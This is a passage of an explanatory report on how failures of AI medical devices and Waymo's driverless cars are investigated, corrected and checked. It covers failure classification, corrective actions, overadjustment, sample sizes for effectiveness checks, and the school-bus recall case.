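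The FDA has begun work on a different source of evidence, measurements of how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that the agency gave ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical safety, a contract to help develop a way of making these measurements. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026 and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, budget or names of hospitals. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports.

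The project could supply the repeated measurements that recall and injury records lack, but it has not yet published any. To measure drift in a tool like the X-ray system, the hospitals would have to record every use and software version, re-read a sample of unflagged images, and keep the same definition of a collapsed lung from year to year.

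## Choosing a corrective action and checking that it worked

After any report has gone to a regulator, the quality team still has to choose a disposition, a recorded decision on what kind of failure occurred and what to do about it. The X-ray hospital's case is awkward because nothing has broken, but the tool misses more collapsed lungs there than its overall miss rate of 8% suggests. Given the hospital's mix of scanners, the team should expect seven misses in 50, so nine is unremarkable. The tool's weakness on portable images dates from before its release.

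### Intrinsic, locatable or indeterminate

Kayla Britt's article in Med Device Online proposes a flowchart for this decision. The investigator first confirms that the failure is real, as a drug laboratory checks for an analyst's mistake before blaming the batch. The investigator then looks for a defect in a particular component and replays the case a number of times fixed in advance. There are three possible results:

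| Result | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The failure belongs to the system's normal variation, and no single correction would remove it | Monitor further cases |
| Locatable | A component has a defect that someone can find and correct | Take corrective action |
| Indeterminate | The records needed to decide are missing | Treat the gap as a data-integrity finding before choosing a disposition |

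In the drug-manufacturing case, a log showing that the agent had opened the document for the wrong strength would make the failure locatable. Without that log, the failure would be indeterminate, and the company would fix its logging first. This third result matters because a company that kept no logs could otherwise blame its failures on chance and never have to correct anything.

Britt asks the organisation to prepare before release. A team from several departments writes a guide to classifying failures and sets alert and action levels for each type based on its severity. The system must save its inputs, retrieved documents and configuration on every run. Staff also check the data the system will inherit. Data specialists supply the evidence, validation staff verify it, and the owner of the business process decides whether the data are good enough.

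The flowchart is a proposal by one practitioner, Britt of Britt Biocomputing. It was published in November 2026, so it has no track record yet, and its logic rests on an analogy with drug-testing rules. A fair test would be to give several teams the same set of failures with known causes and count how often they reach the right result. Britt designed the flowchart for systems that can give different outputs for the same input. The deterministic X-ray tool needs only one replay, but the three results still apply.

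The main objection to the label "intrinsic" is that a supplier could call any embarrassing output normal variation and end the investigation. Britt answers that nobody may use the label without a validated baseline for that type of failure and class of input, and that it covers only the variation that remains after the investigator has ruled out locatable defects.

This answer works against a supplier that has measured nothing, but less well against one that measured a high failure rate and accepted it. The X-ray tool's misses on portable images are consistent with its validated miss rate of 20%, and no component is faulty, so the flowchart would probably lead to monitoring, even though the manufacturer could still improve the tool on those images. "Intrinsic" should therefore mean only that no defect explains the failure, and whether the baseline failure rate is acceptable should be a separate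 decision. The team also needs to define the classes of input beforehand, or someone can widen a class until its failure rate looks normal.

For a failure whose cause does seem locatable, Feng and colleagues suggest a cause-and-effect diagram, with the drop in performance at the head and possible causes on the branches. The team then has to check each cause against the whole pattern of failures. NSF's *Why CAPA Keeps Failing and What Strong Organizations Do Differently* describes an investigation of injector pens that took too much force to push. An engineer blamed the spring, but the spring couldn't explain why only 25% of the pens had the problem. NSF sells help with CAPA, so it has a reason to describe the usual practice as poor, but the test it recommends is sound. At the X-ray hospital, a broken connection to the radiologists' worklist would have affected both types of scanner, so it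 doesn't explain why eight of the nine misses came from portable ones.

NSF also distinguishes a correction from a corrective action. A manufacturer found water in its resin, replaced a pipe that had a hole in it, and closed the CAPA. This was only a correction, because nobody had asked why the hole formed and the next pipe could fail in the same way. An AI team makes the same mistake when it corrects the label on one document without asking how the wrong label got there.

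### Matching the action to the cause

Different causes call for different actions, and each action can do harm of its own:

| Action | When it fits | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and monitor | Failures match an acceptable baseline and no component is faulty | Staff stop looking, and a slow rise goes unnoticed |
| Add a human check | The failure is serious and a person can recognise it | The checker trusts the system or makes the same mistake |
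| Change the threshold | The model ranks cases well but flags too few or too many | Fewer misses bring more false alarms, or the reverse |
| Recalibrate | Predicted risks are too high or too low across the board | Wrong labels or successful treatment have distorted the observed rates |
| Retrain | The correct answers have changed, or the model is weak on a kind of input that new data can cover | The new version fails on cases the old one got right |
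| Restrict use | The model is unreliable on an identifiable kind of input | The excluded cases lose whatever benefit the model gave |
| Repair the upstream source | A connected system sends wrong data | Other components had adapted to the fault |

Suppose the hospital lowered the X-ray tool's threshold, and the tool then found three more collapsed lungs a month but flagged 6% of the other patients instead of 2%. False alarms would rise from 99 to 297 a month, or 66 more for each extra collapse found. Radiologists would read all those X-rays early, which would delay care for the patients whose flags were correct.

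Recalibration rescales a model's probabilities to match observed rates. In the septic shock example, 40 of 100 flagged patients would develop shock with ordinary care, but treatment reduced the number to 24. If the hospital recalibrated the model to 24%, doctors would see a lower risk and might treat fewer patients, in which case more patients would develop shock.

Turning the tool off for portable images would have gained little in the bad month. The tool flagged 22 of the 30 portable cases, and those patients would have lost their early reading, while the other eight would still have gone unflagged. This restriction helps only if radiologists read an image less carefully, or take longer to read it, because the tool did not flag it.

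Even a correct repair can expose another fault, as Anthropic found in 2025 when its engineers removed a workaround that had been hiding a second bug. Similarly, if a hospital corrects its count of emergency visits, a model trained on the old count will receive values that no longer mean what they did in training.

### The cost of adjusting after every error

Sometimes the best action is to leave the system alone. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught Shewhart's methods to manufacturers, explained why with a funnel experiment. An operator drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a mark on a table, and each marble lands slightly off the mark. If the operator never moves the funnel, the errors have a variance of σ².

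Now suppose the operator tries to help. When a marble lands 2 cm to the right of the mark, the operator moves the funnel 2 cm to the left, and does the same after every drop. Let e_t be the random scatter of drop t. If the funnel is at position f_t, the marble lands at f_t + e_t. Moving the funnel back by that distance leaves it at −e_t, so the next marble lands at

y_{t+1} = e_{t+1} − e_t

The two scatters are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ². The operator has doubled the variance by correcting errors that had no correctable cause.

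Feng and colleagues imagine a blood-pressure tool whose forecasts are within 5 mmHg of the true value 95% of the time. If its errors were independent and normally distributed, and an engineer corrected each forecast by the previous error, only 83% would be that close, and errors above 5 mmHg would be more than three times as common.

Adjustment is right when the errors have a lasting offset, but the team should estimate that offset from many cases. A single correction based on the average of 25 errors adds only 4% to the variance. Retraining a model after each complaint is more like moving the funnel after every marble, which adds much more variance.

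An unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one, an effect called regression to the mean, so an unnecessary adjustment can look successful, just as reverting a change can. If the X-ray tool's true miss rate at this hospital is 14%, as its mix of scanners suggests, there is a 74% chance that the next month has fewer than nine misses without any adjustment. If the true rate is 18%, the chance is still 44%.

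The manufacturer with 20 hospitals could mistake random variation for a training effect every month. If the tool's miss rate was 8% everywhere, each hospital would average four misses a month, but the one with the most would typically have at least eight. If the manufacturer sent a trainer there, the hospital would average four misses the next month even if the training had no effect. To avoid this mistake, the manufacturer could choose two or three hospitals with similarly bad months, send the trainer to some of them, chosen at random, and compare the results.

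### How many cases a check needs

Suppose the manufacturer releases a new version meant to cut the miss rate on portable images from 20% to 10%. With this hospital's mix of scanners, the overall miss rate would be 0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 10% = 8%. The team wants to tell whether the miss rate has returned to 8% or is still 18%.

The test should start from the assumption that the rate is still 18%, so that the new version has to prove itself. With a 5% risk of accepting a version that changed nothing, and an 80% chance of recognising one that works, the number of cases is approximately

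n = [(1.645 × √(0.18 × 0.82) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / (0.18 − 0.08)]² ≈ 74

The factors 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard normal distribution for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. An exact binomial calculation gives a slightly smaller sample of 70 confirmed cases, and the new version passes if it misses seven or fewer of them.

Two weeks with few misses is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked. The hospital would confirm about 25 collapsed lungs in that time. If the tool missed two, its observed miss rate would be 8%, but a tool that still missed 18% would miss two or fewer 15% of the time. The team could allow at most one miss, but a tool restored to an 8% miss rate would then fail the check 61% of the time.

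Even 74 cases may be too few, because the 18% came from a month that the team noticed for being bad. If the true rate was 14%, the improvement to detect is smaller:

| Rates to tell apart | Confirmed cases needed | Time at 50 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 18% and 8% | 74 | 6 weeks |
| 14% and 8% | 177 | 3.5 months |
| 18% and 14% | 534 | almost 11 months |

The last row would apply if the hospital had fixed only a smaller fault, such as a problem with its scanners' software, and the weakness on portable images remained. The team should therefore write down the expected rate, the number of cases and the pass mark before it makes the change.

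This conflicts with how many companies manage CAPA. According to NSF, they set a fixed deadline of 30 or 45 days and treat closing the record on time as the main measure of success. At the X-ray hospital, collecting 74 cases takes about 45 days, and late diagnoses may take another 30 days to arrive. A team with a 45-day limit would have to declare success before it had the evidence. It would be better to close the repair on time and keep the effectiveness check open.

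If the hospital kept its images, it can get an earlier answer by running the new version on old cases. This compares both versions on the same patients, so differences between months can't affect the result. But it can't show how radiologists will respond to the new version, and the nine misses are poor evidence if the manufacturer used them to design the repair.

### Retesting old cases and planning changes in advance

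A retrained model can lose abilities that its predecessor had, so the manufacturer has to repeat the original tests. Suppose it retrains the X-ray tool and runs it on the 400 validation cases. The new version finds ten of the collapsed lungs on portable images that the old one missed, but it misses eight on fixed-scanner images that the old one found:

| Type of scanner | Cases | Old misses | New misses |
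|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 320 | 16 (5%) | 24 (7.5%) |
| Portable | 80 | 16 (20%) | 6 (7.5%) |
| All | 400 | 32 (8%) | 30 (7.5%) |

The overall rate has hardly changed, but the update would be good for this hospital and bad for a clinic that has only fixed scanners. The manufacturer should also keep some cases that its developers never see. If they adjust each version until it passes the same 400 cases, the results will gradually become a less reliable guide to how the model performs on new patients.

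Regulation affects how quickly a manufacturer can release such an update. In 2022, Feng and colleagues wrote that FDA required algorithms to stay locked after approval. That December, Congress authorized FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the changes it expects to make. It then sets out a protocol for each change, covering the data, retraining, tests with their pass marks, and release of the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

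For the X-ray tool, a plan might allow a version retrained on more portable images if its miss rate on portable images falls below 15% and its miss rate on fixed ones rises by no more than one percentage point. The version in the table would fail the second condition. Such a plan prevents the manufacturer from choosing the thresholds after seeing the results. But it covers only foreseen changes, so a failure with an unexpected cause may still require a new application. It also doesn't control changes the hospital makes, such as to its scanners.

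### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

Public records describe a repair to Waymo's driverless cars and what happened after it. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo gives its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software in some cars then classified them as blocking the bus, and they drove on to clear its path. The priority-vehicle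 rule had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the failure came from the combination of the old rule and the new predictions.

The first known event took place on September 22. On October 17, the regulator opened an investigation after a media report of a car driving around a school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) stated that the cars drove about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had very likely occurred. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On October 30, the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it installed the fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17.

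Austin ISD (2025), the school district of Austin, Texas, told Waymo on November 20 that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo reported software updates in a letter dated November 5. In one, a car drove on just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were not working and demanded that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours.

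The evidence for that conclusion was still weak. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the latest incident was on November 14, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix, so some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. An investigator would need to know each car's software version to tell, and NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo for that information on December 3.

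An incident on December 1 was stronger evidence, because by then every affected car had the fix. In FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, a school district official said the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed it. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall the next day, and the company filed it on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but required no new work, because Waymo had already installed the remedy, a software update, in November. The filing listed 12 citations between September 25 and November 14, and no collisions.

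CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin by January 2026, at least five of them since the district's letter. At the earlier rate, there would have been about ten in the roughly seven school weeks in between. The fix may therefore have reduced the violations without ending them, but both counts are small and may be incomplete.

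The immediate cause of one of the January incidents was different: a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident. It is a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked the assistant, who was in Michigan, whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

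The car had stopped and asked for help, and the human check failed. Even if a test had shown that the November fix removed the faulty reasoning about priority vehicles, the incident could still have happened. The effectiveness check therefore has to count every time a car passes a stopped school bus, whatever the reason. The car's own records may not be enough, because it might not log a violation if it has been told the signals are off. The buses' cameras provide an independent record.

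Waymo would need far less time than the X-ray hospital to collect enough cases. It told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If the number is 2,000, the 12 citations correspond to fewer than one violation per thousand encounters. By the rule of three, about 3,000 encounters without a violation would rule out a rate above one in a thousand, and the cars would reach that number in less than two weeks. NHTSA asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would provide the denominator for the violation rate. Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, but that comparison doesn't show whether the fix worked.

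Waymo could have restricted use while it looked for a lasting repair. CBS News reports that the company refused the district's request to stop driving during school bus hours. Waymo did restrict its cars in response to two later defects, according to NHTSA. After finding that the cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways, it limited freeway driving until a remedy was ready. After a defect that let cars drive into standing water, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Stopping for more than eight hours a day would have left passengers without rides, but it would have prevented violations during those hours whatever their cause.

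The incidents continued into spring, and the NTSB added one from March 25 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the agency came after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The remedy was therefore not enough to stop the violations. They did not necessarily become more frequent, because the later period is longer and the number of encounters may have grown.

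Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If citations had continued at even one a month, the chance of none in the roughly 20 school weeks since then would be about 1%. Its cars therefore probably behave better, unless the police or school districts have changed how they record violations. But the improvement came months after the November fix and may be due to later changes. NHTSA is still trying to determine what caused the incidents after the remedy, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause.
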